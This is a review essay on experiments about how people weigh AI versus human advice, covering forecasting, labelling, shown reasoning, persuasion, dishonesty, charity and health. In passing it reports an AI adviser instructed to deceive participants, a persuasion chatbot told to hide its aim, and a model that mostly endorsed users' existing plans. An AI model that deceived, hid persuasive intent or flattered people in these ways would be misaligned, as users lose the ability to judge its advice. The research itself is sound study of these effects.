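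People without feedback could still spot some bad arguments. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81 per cent of the time if it was right and 48 per cent if it was wrong. In the second experiment, they also rated the consistently right adviser as making fewer mistakes. Yet they did not apply what they had noticed about the adviser to the next question. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

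Feedback also did not produce ideal reliance. On a question with two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the other option must be correct. Someone who trusted the record completely would therefore never have adopted the answer of an adviser that had always been wrong. In the first experiment, 61 per cent still adopted its answer after seeing it fail four times, well above the 40 per cent that the researchers estimated would switch by chance.

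A good record could mislead people too. In the third experiment, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer in the fifth round. After four correct answers, it talked two-thirds of participants out of an answer they had been almost certain about. Their trust was reasonable given what they had seen. People also struggled to work out why the adviser had been wrong. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the AI had instructions to mislead them. Knowing that the partner was an AI would not have settled which it was, since an AI can do either.

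In the fourth experiment, a perfect record raised reliance on GPT-5 by 35 points compared with a mixed record, but raised reliance on human advisers by only 6 points, which was not significant. People may regard a machine's past performance as a better guide to its next answer than a person's. Alternatively, the human advisers may often have given poor reasons even for correct answers, and so got less credit for being right. If the first explanation is correct, disclosing that an adviser is an AI could make people learn faster from its successes and failures. Testing this would require presenting the same adviser under a human label and an AI label.

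### Stating how accurate the AI is

People learn slowly even from immediate feedback when advisers differ less in accuracy than they did in these experiments. An adviser with 60 per cent accuracy will get at least eight of its first ten answers right about one time in six, while one with 80 per cent accuracy will get seven or fewer right about one time in three. After ten rounds, people could easily mistake one for the other. A disclosure can spare people from having to learn the adviser's accuracy this way by stating it along with the adviser's identity, which gives them the information about the adviser that the best-weight formula requires.

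Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested the effect of disclosing an AI's accuracy in a lie-detection task. Participants read five transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two of them were lying. They guessed who was telling the truth in each transcript, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The researchers selected guesses by GPT-4 so that the AI was right in one, two or three of the five. All participants knew that the guesses came from an AI, but only some were told how accurate it was, so the experiment isolates the effect of stating its accuracy.

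People who weren't told the worst AI's accuracy ended up less accurate than they had been alone. It was right 20 per cent of the time, less than the 33 per cent expected from guessing, but they had assumed it was better. People who were told its accuracy relied on it less and avoided the loss. The best AI improved people's accuracy whether or not they were told the figure, because it performed about as well as they expected.

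The researchers used different transcripts for each AI, and the worst AI's transcripts were harder for participants even without advice. Comparing the three AIs is therefore risky, but this does not affect the comparison between people who had the same AI with and without the accuracy figure.

People who know an AI's average accuracy still have to judge each of its answers. That average also has to come from cases similar to the one they are judging. An AI that reads typed medical notes accurately may do badly on handwritten ones, and a person who relies on the published average will then trust it too much on those.

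### Showing the AI's reasoning

Showing people an AI's reasoning might solve this problem by letting them check each answer for mistakes. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, with 752 people who played hiring managers. In each of 40 rounds, they decided whether to hire a job candidate, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision but received no feedback between rounds. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw a short passage of reasoning and a third also saw a longer version.

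For the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both had ratings of the candidate's education and experience. For the last 20, participants also had a rating of personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others in the formula for the correct answer. Participants were told in the instructions that the AI did not have this rating. They could use it to do better than the AI, so they had good reason to overrule the AI more often.

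People used information the AI lacked, but less when they could see its reasoning. In the last 20 rounds, their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3 per cent of the time when it showed no reasoning, 81.3 per cent when it showed the short version and 81.7 per cent when it showed the long one. Having an extra rating that the AI lacked raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning led people to make less use of what they knew and the AI didn't.

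The differences in accuracy probably overstate the harm. Reasoning also made people slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds, when the AI was the better judge and they were right to agree with it. Part of their smaller gain therefore reflects a better start. The rise in agreement in the last 20 rounds is clearer evidence of crowding out, because by then people had information that should have made them more sceptical.

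Showing the reasoning increased agreement about as much, if not more, when people knew more than the AI as when they didn't. A stated accuracy of 20 per cent is a reason to doubt an adviser, but the displayed reasoning always ended in support of the recommendation. The reasoning could still have helped people who compared it with the personality rating and noticed what was missing. The results suggest that many people instead took it as a sign of competence, and even the short version had this effect.

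Telling people what the AI did not know worked better, but Chen and colleagues gave everyone this information together with the new rating, so its separate effect is unclear. Between the two halves of the experiment, agreement fell by 11.5 points without reasoning and by about 9 points with it. Chen and colleagues suggest letting users interrupt the AI to ask whether it has considered a particular fact, or having the AI ask users what they know before it makes a recommendation. In the hiring task, the AI could have asked for the personality rating and used it, so participants would not have had to choose between their own information and the AI's advice.

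## Numerical estimates, forecasts and problem solving

The best-known evidence that people avoid algorithms comes from experiments in which participants had to bet on a forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues published five such experiments in 2015. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how real business students had ranked among their classmates, as a percentile. They saw details such as each student's test scores, work experience and essay quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same details.

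Some participants first made predictions for 15 students and saw how each student had done. Others saw 15 of the model's predictions with the true results, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students. The bonus was a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

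Betting on the model earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for participants' own predictions. But people who had seen the model's results bet on it much less often. The test statistics imply a gap of about 40 percentage points between people who had seen both sets of results and those who had not seen the model's. The difference remained even among people who had seen the model outperform them.

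The model's predictions were more accurate than participants' own but still missed by 23 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for participants. People who saw only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.49 on a five-point scale, against 3.04 in the control group. People who saw only their own results rated their confidence in themselves at 2.47, against 2.70, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the experiments, seeing a model's errors always lowered confidence in the model, but seeing a human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one of four. People who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in it and in the human, and most people with equal confidence bet on the human.

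In two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 people, the model had a much bigger advantage. Participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. People who had seen their own results and the model's still bet on the model less often than people who had not seen it perform, but only by about 13 and 16 percentage points. A large advantage may partly offset the effect of seeing the model make errors. The comparison with the student task is loose, though, because these participants were online workers and bet on one forecast instead of ten.

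In another experiment, 354 people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's. They also avoided the model after seeing it perform, so pride in one's own judgment can't fully explain the results.

None of these experiments varied the label while keeping the predictions the same. They show that people hold errors against a known algorithm, but not whether people would hold the same errors against an adviser they believed was human.

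### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues kept the advice the same, and people gave more weight to an "algorithm" in the photograph task and in other tasks. The table shows the average weight people gave the advice.

| Task | People | Algorithm label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a stranger's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
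| Predict romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess a stranger's weight, repeated | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In the song and attraction tasks, the human label said that the advice combined the views of 275 or 48 people. Participants still gave more weight to an algorithm they knew nothing about, although the number of people should have counted in the human advice's favour. After reading the materials for the attraction task, 119 specialist researchers predicted on average that people would give 0.14 more weight to the advice with the human label, but people gave it 0.12 less.

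These participants had never seen the algorithm make a mistake, which explains much of the difference between findings of aversion and findings of appreciation. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who had no information about past performance. Among those choosing between the model and another participant, 88 per cent bet on the model, compared with 66 per cent of those choosing between the model and themselves. Prahl and Van Swol, in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, also failed to find that people generally use human advice more than automated advice. People seem to view algorithms favourably on tasks like these until they see them make errors. The gap between 88 and 66 per cent also suggests that some apparent aversion to algorithms is attachment to one's own opinion.

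In the photograph task, giving the algorithm's advice more weight made people more accurate, because the advice was almost exactly right. But people can rely more on an algorithm than on a person and still use its advice far too little. In another experiment, with 671 people, some learned that their advice came from one person chosen at random from 314, and others that it came from an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. The best weights were 0.5 for the person and nearly 1 for the algorithm, so people underweighted the algorithm's advice by much more.

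### Experts who ignore both labels

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 online workers with 70 national security professionals, mostly US government employees or contractors. Both groups guessed the weight of the person in the photograph and made forecasts. They estimated the chances that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally start leaving the EU before July 2017.

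The online workers gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm, while the professionals gave little weight to advice under either label. This looks more like a general reluctance to take advice than a dislike of algorithms, but it still leads experts to under-use machine advice.

The professionals forecast about as accurately as the online workers when the advice was labelled as human, but less accurately when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm hurt the professionals' accuracy, but this is based on only three events, and the advice was poor on one of them. It put the chance of cyber sanctions at 12 per cent, and a government imposed them two days before the deadline.

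The researchers scored the forecasts by adding up the squared errors for both possible outcomes, so that 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst score. The advice averaged 0.68 over the three events, whereas someone who answered 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.5. Copying the advice would therefore have helped only people whose own forecasts were even worse. The professionals' habit would make their forecasts much less accurate if the adviser were consistently good, but these three events are weak evidence of how much.

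Professional experience does not always remove the label's effect. Vodrahalli and colleagues found much the same pattern in dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion and in lay participants doing everyday tasks.

### Choosing a source and revising an estimate

Participants in the experiments on aversion and appreciation also faced different decisions. Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose one source and rely on it entirely, while most of Logg and colleagues' participants could adjust their estimates part of the way towards the advice.

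Suppose a person's own errors have a spread of 20 and they believe the model's errors have a spread of 18. They should bet on the model. If they can instead revise their own forecast after seeing the model's, and the two sets of errors are independent, they should give the model's forecast a weight of 0.55. If a few visible mistakes then raise their estimate of the model's spread to 22, they should bet on their own forecasts, but the weight should fall only to 0.45. Because a small change in belief can reverse the bet while barely changing the weight, a 40-point drop in the share of people who bet on a model doesn't mean that people now think it is useless or would ignore its advice.

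Relying entirely on either the model or the person also wastes information, so people have some reason to dislike having to choose. If the model's spread is 18, its mean squared error is 324 and the person's is 400, but the best weighted average of the two has a mean squared error of 179.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A slight change can't capture much of the benefit of averaging their own forecast with the algorithm's, so people probably also value having some control. They may therefore resist a disclosed AI adviser less when they can use its advice as a starting point than when it would make the decision for them.

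The effect of feedback can reverse depending on whether people choose between forecasts or take advice. In earlier experiments where people predicted an outcome from cues, such as a student's grades, they preferred algorithms until they saw the outcomes and preferred human judgment afterwards. Research on time series, in which people extend a line of past values, found the opposite. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, noticed that the cue experiments had asked people to choose between forecasts, while the time-series experiments had asked them to take advice. When they had people choose between time-series forecasts, the results matched those of the cue experiments.

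In a second experiment, guidance on how accurate each kind of forecast was could eliminate the effect of feedback. In two more experiments, the wording of the labels influenced which forecast people chose. These results concern preference, so they don't show whether anyone forecast more accurately.

### Forecasts of world events

People's stated preferences for human or machine advisers poorly predict how they use advice. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023), people forecast geopolitical events. They said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. In a second study, participants preferred a hybrid of the two on both subjects. But these preferences did not affect how persuasive participants found advice from each source. When they decided whether to revise a forecast, they responded mainly to how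 far the advice was from their own view and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

The label did not improve accuracy either. Himmelstein (2022), in *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice*, reports that people in this line of research revised only about half of their forecasts. The advice pooled the judgments of many forecasters and would have made people more accurate on average, whatever its label. Since people did not revise more under one label than another, neither disclosing nor hiding an algorithm would have recovered the accuracy they lost by not revising more.

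Preferences between advisers may matter more when people seek advice than when they receive it without asking. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) describes two experiments in which participants had to pick an adviser before they saw any advice. They tended to pick the human–algorithm hybrid when it was available, but they revised their forecasts similarly whichever adviser they picked, and having the hybrid available did not make them more accurate. When advice carried a charge, participants asked for it less often but gained more accuracy from it, probably because they saved their requests for questions on which they needed help.

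People can benefit from advice they know comes from an AI. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave forecasters one of two assistants based on large language models, one designed to imitate highly accurate forecasters and the other to be overconfident and neglect how often similar events happen. Forecasters with either assistant were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than a control group. This difference can't be attributed to the AI label, because nobody received the same help under a human label.

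### Questions with a right answer

The label made little difference in geopolitical forecasting, but it matters in other tasks because people have firm ideas about what machines are good at. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' four tasks, people followed identical advice more often when it was labelled as coming from the source they expected to do better. The percentages in brackets show how many participants expected that source to do better.

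| Task | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy of advice | Expected to do better | Label that people followed more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating paintings | 66% | 77% | AI (67%) | AI |
| Recognising cities | 72% | 81% | AI (62%) | AI |
| Guessing incomes | 70% | 73% | AI (66%) | AI |
| Detecting sarcasm | 73% | 79% | Humans (80%) | Human |

The advice was more accurate than the participants in every task, so following it more should have raised their accuracy on average. Accuracy did rise more under the AI label in the first three tasks. In the sarcasm task, it rose equally under both labels, even though participants used the advice less often under the AI label. That task had more questions on which the advice was wrong, so the extra reliance under the human label led to mistakes as well as right answers.

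In 2023, Zhang gave 118 students advice on exam questions in 25 subjects. The advice came from GPT-3.5, a model behind the early ChatGPT, but was attributed to either an "AI chatbot" or an "expert". The label had no significant effect. When the advice came without a written justification, the expert label lowered its weight by an estimated 0.03. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.09 higher, so an effect as large as the 0.12 that Logg and colleagues found for romantic attraction remains possible. Logg and colleagues also compared an algorithm with ordinary people rather than an expert, whose advice may well carry more weight.

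An average near zero may also hide differences between people. Students who had used chatbots more gave more weight to advice labelled as AI, by about 0.05 for each step on a scale of past use, but past use made no significant difference when the advice was labelled as expert. Zhang calculated that the students gave the advice less than half the weight it deserved and would have scored better by trusting ChatGPT more. They misjudged its accuracy in 11 of the 25 subjects.

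Beliefs about what AI can do also change over time. In the news-article task that Fu and Hanaki used, students in Osaka relied more on GPT-4 than on their peers. A later round added advice from linguists. Students relied on the linguists more than on their peers. Reliance on the linguists was also higher than reliance on GPT-4 in the later round, but lower than reliance on GPT-4 in the first. Fu and Hanaki attribute the drop in reliance on GPT-4 between rounds to changing beliefs about whether AI can detect AI-written text.

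The Osaka students became more accurate mainly when they relied on good advice. Relying more on GPT-4 helped them because its advice was better than their peers'. A trusted name will not make users more accurate if the tool gives bad advice.

### Solving problems with a hidden AI teammate

Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate*, found that people accepted fewer of an AI's suggestions when they believed it was human. Participants solved chess puzzles and designed trusses, the frameworks of triangles that support roofs and bridges. Their teammate was always an AI, but some of them believed it was another person. The researchers also varied how well the AI performed.

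Participants accepted the teammate's decisions more often when they knew it was an AI. However, the joint results depended on how well the teammate performed, not on whether it was labeled an AI. The researchers caution against deceiving people about an AI's identity. In these tasks, deception would have reduced acceptance somewhat without improving performance.

In *Teamwork and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, too, the teammate's true identity mattered more than the label, but here the human was the better partner. Each participant did a simulated bomb-disposal task with a human teammate and an AI one, and the experimenters misled some participants about which was which. Teams with a human teammate made fewer mistakes and solved more puzzles in less time. Participants also rated the team's performance higher when their teammate was human, whichever they believed it was.

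Participants who were familiar and comfortable with AI trusted AI teammates less and human teammates more, while the less familiar participants did the reverse. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that students gave ChatGPT's advice more weight if they had used chatbots before. A possible explanation is that experience teaches people what AI does well, and that AI did well on exam questions and badly at bomb disposal.

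### Advice that people must act on

Guessing a stranger's weight has no consequences beyond a small bonus. People respond differently to advice when they must live with the decision. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a summary from the American Marketing Association, describes a meta-analysis that separated people who only evaluated advice from people who had to decide whether to follow it. The first group rated human and AI advice about equally, while the second generally preferred human advice.

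People were more willing to adopt a health plan when a human recommended it, but rated an AI's plan just as highly when they did not have to follow it. The preference for humans weakened when the decision seemed remote, for example because it had little personal relevance. This helps explain why experiments with photographs and song charts did not find a preference for humans. A weaker preference for humans would not by itself make people prefer algorithms, so participants in those experiments must also have thought the algorithm was better at the task.

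*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested reliance among customers at two branches of a German savings bank. For each of ten real personal loans, customers received an imaginary 100 euros and decided whether to invest it, first alone and then after seeing advice. Twenty lottery winners were each paid real money based on one of their decisions. The advice came from an AI, from a banker who had worked with an AI, or from a banker who had done so without customers being told. The analysis covered 130 customers.

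The two groups with a banker received the same advice, so comparing them directly tests the effect of disclosure. Customers who knew about the AI followed the advice about 5 percentage points less often (95 per cent confidence interval from 13 points less to 2 points more), a difference that could be due to chance. Revealing that a banker used AI may therefore reduce reliance only slightly, but the groups had just 42 and 43 customers, so a substantial reduction is still possible.

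Leaving out the banker made a bigger difference. After adjusting for differences in the advice, Yang and colleagues estimate that customers followed the banker and AI 15.5 percentage points more often than the AI alone. On the four loans where the advice was identical, 79 per cent of final decisions matched it when it came from the banker and AI, compared with 68 per cent when it came from the AI alone. The advisers' descriptions also differed in ways other than the banker's presence, so the researchers repeated the comparison online with identical advice and the same stated accuracy of about 70 per cent. Agreement was 71 per cent with the banker and 65 per cent without, a borderline difference that became clearer after adjusting for participants' characteristics.

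The researchers found no evidence that people followed the banker's advice because they expected it to be better. They attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust. This fits the meta-analysis, since having a person involved reassures people when they have something to lose.

The reassurance helped customers in this case because seven of the ten recommendations were right, with or without a banker. With a poor AI, the same banker would have led customers to lose more. Yang and colleagues report that payoffs were 45 per cent higher with the banker than with the AI alone. That figure probably overstates the gain in euros, because they added one to each payoff and analysed the logarithm, which greatly magnifies the difference between losing everything and keeping 100 euros. If a defaulted loan paid nothing, avoiding eight more losses in every hundred decisions would produce the same estimate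 but add only about 8 euros per decision.

### When the label moves people towards the best weight

People in most of these experiments gave advice too little weight, so a label that raises the weight will usually help. In the photograph task, the algorithm label raised it from 0.30 to 0.45. If the person's and the adviser's errors are independent, this increase improves accuracy whenever the best weight is above the midpoint, 0.375, which is the case unless the adviser's errors are at least 1.3 times as large as the person's. Disclosing that an adviser is an AI can therefore make people more accurate even when the AI is somewhat less accurate than they are.

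That calculation applies to tasks in which people expect machines to do well, such as estimating quantities or recognising cities. Where they expect humans to do better, as with sarcasm, disclosure lowers the weight they give the advice, which may already be too low. If it cut the weight from 0.45 to 0.30, accuracy would improve only if the adviser's errors were more than 1.3 times as large as the person's. Whether the label helps therefore depends on how well people's expectations about AI match its performance on the task. Those expectations can be out of date, since models improve faster than most people test them.

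Changing the label will have little effect on experts who ignore all advice. They would need some other reason to change their answers, such as seeing how often the advice would have corrected them.

The hardest case is a good AI whose errors are visible. In Dietvorst and colleagues' student task, the model's forecasts were off by 23 percentiles on average and participants' own by 27, but participants had to infer this advantage from 15 noisy results. Concealing that the forecasts came from a model might have protected it from the harsher judgment people apply to algorithms, but those experiments did not test this. The guidance Harvey and De Baets used suggests the honest alternative of disclosing the AI and showing its record next to the person's own.

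## Advice given in words: persuasion, money, health and moral choices

Someone given the suggestion "163 pounds" can only compare it with their own guess and consider who supplied it. Advice in words usually comes with reasons, so a person who reads that importing medicines would save patients money can find the argument convincing without forming any opinion of its author.

A label may therefore change what people think of an adviser without changing their decision. The label bears directly on whether the adviser is trustworthy, but people deciding whether to support a policy can also draw on several arguments they have read. If this is right, experiments that record only ratings will exaggerate how much disclosure changes behaviour. Asking people whether they would follow the advice falls between measuring ratings and measuring behaviour, because they can say yes without acting on it.

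### Political arguments

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies. Few people have strong views on these policies, which included allowing colleges to pay student athletes. One group read that the author was an expert AI model, another that it was a human policy expert, and a third saw no label. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

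Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label (95 per cent confidence interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more), and by practically the same amount with the AI label as with no label. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people found the message or whether they wanted to share it.

These figures limit how large the label effect can be, but they don't rule one out. At the edge of the interval, the AI label would reduce a rise of roughly 10 points by nearly 3. Among older readers, the rise was about 3 points smaller under the AI label than under the human one. Both labels called the author an expert, which may have prevented a penalty that a bare "AI-generated" notice would bring. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that AI labels lowered ratings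 of accuracy but had limited effects beyond that.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested disclosure in July 2026 by having 1,500 British adults chat with GPT-5.6, which argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card and a permanent banner identifying the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions added, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide that it was trying to persuade.

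Support rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the instructions. After statistical adjustment, the no-notice and AI-label groups differed by 0.06 points, and a true difference of much more than 2 points in either direction is unlikely.

The AI label gave people little new information, because 98 to 99 per cent of people in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. The experiment therefore did not test concealment. A 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite, came closer to doing so. Dialogue with a language model was about as persuasive when people believed their partner was human as when they believed it was an AI.

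People who saw the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. It is less clear that they judged the policies better. The estimated reduction appeared on all 60 policies, and it would be surprising if the chatbot's case was poor on every one. Some people may have discounted everything it wrote, including its sound arguments.

The way AI persuades may help explain why AI labels have so little effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite competitive debaters, with a 4.6-point lead over the debaters on a 100-point scale. It also wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and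 speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

Across 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. These are correlations between group averages, so they don't prove that each extra claim persuades. But if much of the effect comes from the number of claims, an AI label leaves that cause in place, because readers still see every claim.

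### Advice to lie

Moral advice might be an exception. People may not care who supplies the facts about drug prices but still think that a machine should not tell them what is right. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, tested this with a task in which participants could earn more by lying. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, and those selected for payment earned another 50 pence for each additional point. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports should average 3.5.

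Before rolling, most of the 1,817 participants read a short piece of advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. People wrote some of the advice, and GPT-J, an early language model that the researchers had trained further on the human advice, wrote the rest. Participants were either told whether a person or GPT-J had written their advice or told that there was a 50 per cent chance of each.

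Without advice, reports averaged 3.98, so some people were already lying. After AI advice to lie, the average was 4.59 when participants did not know the source and 4.61 when they knew it was an AI, a difference of 0.02 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.24 to 0.29). After human advice to lie, the average was 4.58 when participants did not know the source. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, whether a human or an AI wrote it.

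The comparison is between a disclosed AI and an unknown author, so it doesn't show what would happen if people were sure that a human had written the advice. In the unknown condition, participants guessed the author correctly 49.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance. But Leib and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of disclosed human advice and disclosed AI advice, which suggests that belief in a human author doesn't make advice to lie much more effective.

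Participants who knew whether their adviser was an AI or a human shared responsibility with both to a similar degree. On a scale from 0 (I am fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser is), they averaged 28 with an AI and 27 with a human. This counts against the idea that people would resist an AI's advice to lie because it is harder to share blame with software. Participants also considered lying more justifiable after advice to lie than after advice to be honest. People who already want an excuse to lie may accept one from either kind of adviser. This would also explain why advice to be honest, which costs money to follow, had no effect.

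### Trusted advisers and unchanged donations

Maier and colleagues looked for the same gap between ratings and behaviour in an ordinary conversation about giving to charity. Some of their 572 participants served as advisers. The others decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, either alone or after a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or one of the advisers. The labels identifying the chat partner as an AI or a human were always true.

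People rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers. The gap between the average ratings was 0.92 times the typical spread of the ratings (d = 0.92). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the AI group would give a higher rating than a random person from the human group about 74 per cent of the time. Yet people gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

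The result doesn't show that people trusted the AI but declined to rely on it, because an experiment can reveal greater reliance on one adviser only if their advice differs. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. The AI also endorsed what people already planned in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for humans, and when an adviser endorses a plan, following the advice leads to the same choice as ignoring it.

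In conversation, the AI moved towards whatever donation the person had in mind. This approval did not reflect a fixed opinion about charity, because the same model gave away the full £97 in all 20 attempts when the researchers asked it to make the decision itself. People who saw more agreement from their adviser also found it less manipulative, so a high trust rating may partly reflect how little the adviser challenged them.

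Everyone who talked to the AI knew it was an AI. Of the people with a human adviser, 64 per cent believed the adviser was human, and the main results were the same in that 64 per cent.

By contrast, Babin and Chauhan (2026), as cited by Maier and colleagues, reported that people preferred human advice in economic games and behaved more generously after it than after AI advice. Most earlier experiments of this kind used one-way messages, which can't be adapted to the recipient's plan during a conversation. Human advice may also be better evidence of what other people consider normal, as Leib and colleagues suggest for their own task. If so, an AI label could make advice about generosity less persuasive even where it has no effect on advice about facts.

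In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, 2,888 people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about something else. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what donations achieve, increased it by 21.3 pence. The difference from Maier and colleagues' result probably has more to do with the AI's goal than with its label, since Claude tried to change the donation, while the AI in their study mostly helped people think about it.

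Changing only an adviser's manner can also affect how people rate its advice without affecting how much they follow it. In Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), *More Isn't Always Better*, presenting a panel of AI advisers in a more human-like way made the advice seem more useful in some tasks but didn't make people conform to the panel more.

### Health advice

Most label experiments on health advice ask people to judge a conversation between a patient and an adviser. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people across two studies the same written answers to questions about smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. The label attributed the answers to a physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI. The third label was the most accurate, because ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had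 edited them.

In the first study, people rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic under the AI label than under the physician label, by 0.28 and 0.27 standard deviations. They found the answers equally easy to understand under both labels. In the second study, people also said they would be less willing to follow the advice under the AI label, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. Assuming a bell curve as before, a random reader of the physician-labelled answers would be more willing to follow the advice than a random reader of the AI-labelled ones about 59 per cent of the time.

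The label that mentioned both a physician and an AI did no better than the one that mentioned only an AI. If a doctor discloses using AI to draft replies, that could reduce confidence about as much as removing the doctor altogether. German bank customers seemed to react less harshly to a banker who had used an AI.

Participants in Reis and colleagues' studies were judging what someone else should do and did not have to act on the advice themselves. The closest measure of behaviour was whether they pressed a button to save a link to the service. Under the physician label 19.3 per cent did so, compared with 18.5 per cent under the AI label and 22.9 per cent under the joint label, and the differences were not significant. Saving a link shows curiosity about a tool rather than reliance on it, so this result is weak evidence that patients would disregard the label.

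Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, found a similar pattern among 1,502 American adults, who read advice attributed to a nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The nurse's advice scored 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, against 3.13 and 3.21 for the two AIs. When people rated whether the patient should take the advice, the nurse's scored 3.36 out of 4, against 3.20 and 3.22. As a share of each scale's range, the AI labels lowered credibility by 8 to 10 per cent but support for following the advice by only about 5 per cent.

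The content of the advice mattered more than its stated source. Half of the participants read recommendations that matched common expectations, and half read ones that were accurate but surprising, for example that someone's chest discomfort probably came from acid reflux. Surprising advice lowered support for following it by 0.28 points, nearly twice as much as either AI label, and by 0.41 points in the chest-pain case. The drop was about the same under every label, so disclosure won't stop patients from rejecting correct advice because it sounds odd.

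People also reacted differently to the label. Those who doubted doctors and trusted their own judgment about health tended to see the AI nurse as more competent. An AI label that makes most patients slightly more cautious could make this group less cautious, which is bad if the AI is wrong.

### Emotional support

The difference between how people rate advice and whether they follow it matters less when they want comfort. A reply meant to make someone feel understood succeeds if they feel understood, so their rating comes close to measuring the outcome.

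Labels do have an effect here. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes two earlier experiments, which appear to be those of Yin and colleagues (2024) and Rubin and colleagues (2025). Rubin and colleagues used only AI-written replies, and people found them more empathetic when they were labeled as human. Yin and colleagues' participants wrote about a difficult situation in their own lives and received a reply from a human or an AI.

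*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that, for those participants, the AI label cancelled out roughly all the gain from the AI's better wording. The label had a smaller effect on political persuasion, where it removed at most a small part of the shift in opinion. Perhaps an argument about drug prices is just as good when it comes from a machine, but sympathy is valuable partly because somebody chose to give it.

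The penalty doesn't always appear. In the original experiments in *Third-party evaluators*, observers rated AI replies as more compassionate than carefully selected human ones, including some by crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from AI. But these observers were judging messages to other people, so they may have paid more attention to the wording than someone in distress would. The paper also cites research in which people who disclosed their feelings in a 25-minute conversation benefited whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. Much of that benefit may have come from what they said themselves, which the label doesn't change.

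In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot*, Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026) had 307 people read ten answers from a possible partner's dating profile, all written by a language model. Labelling the partner as human or AI made no significant difference to how close people felt or how much intimate interest they had. Their reactions depended on how good and how human-like the answers seemed. However, the matchmaking was a mock exercise that couldn't lead to a relationship, so participants had little reason to mind if their match was an AI.

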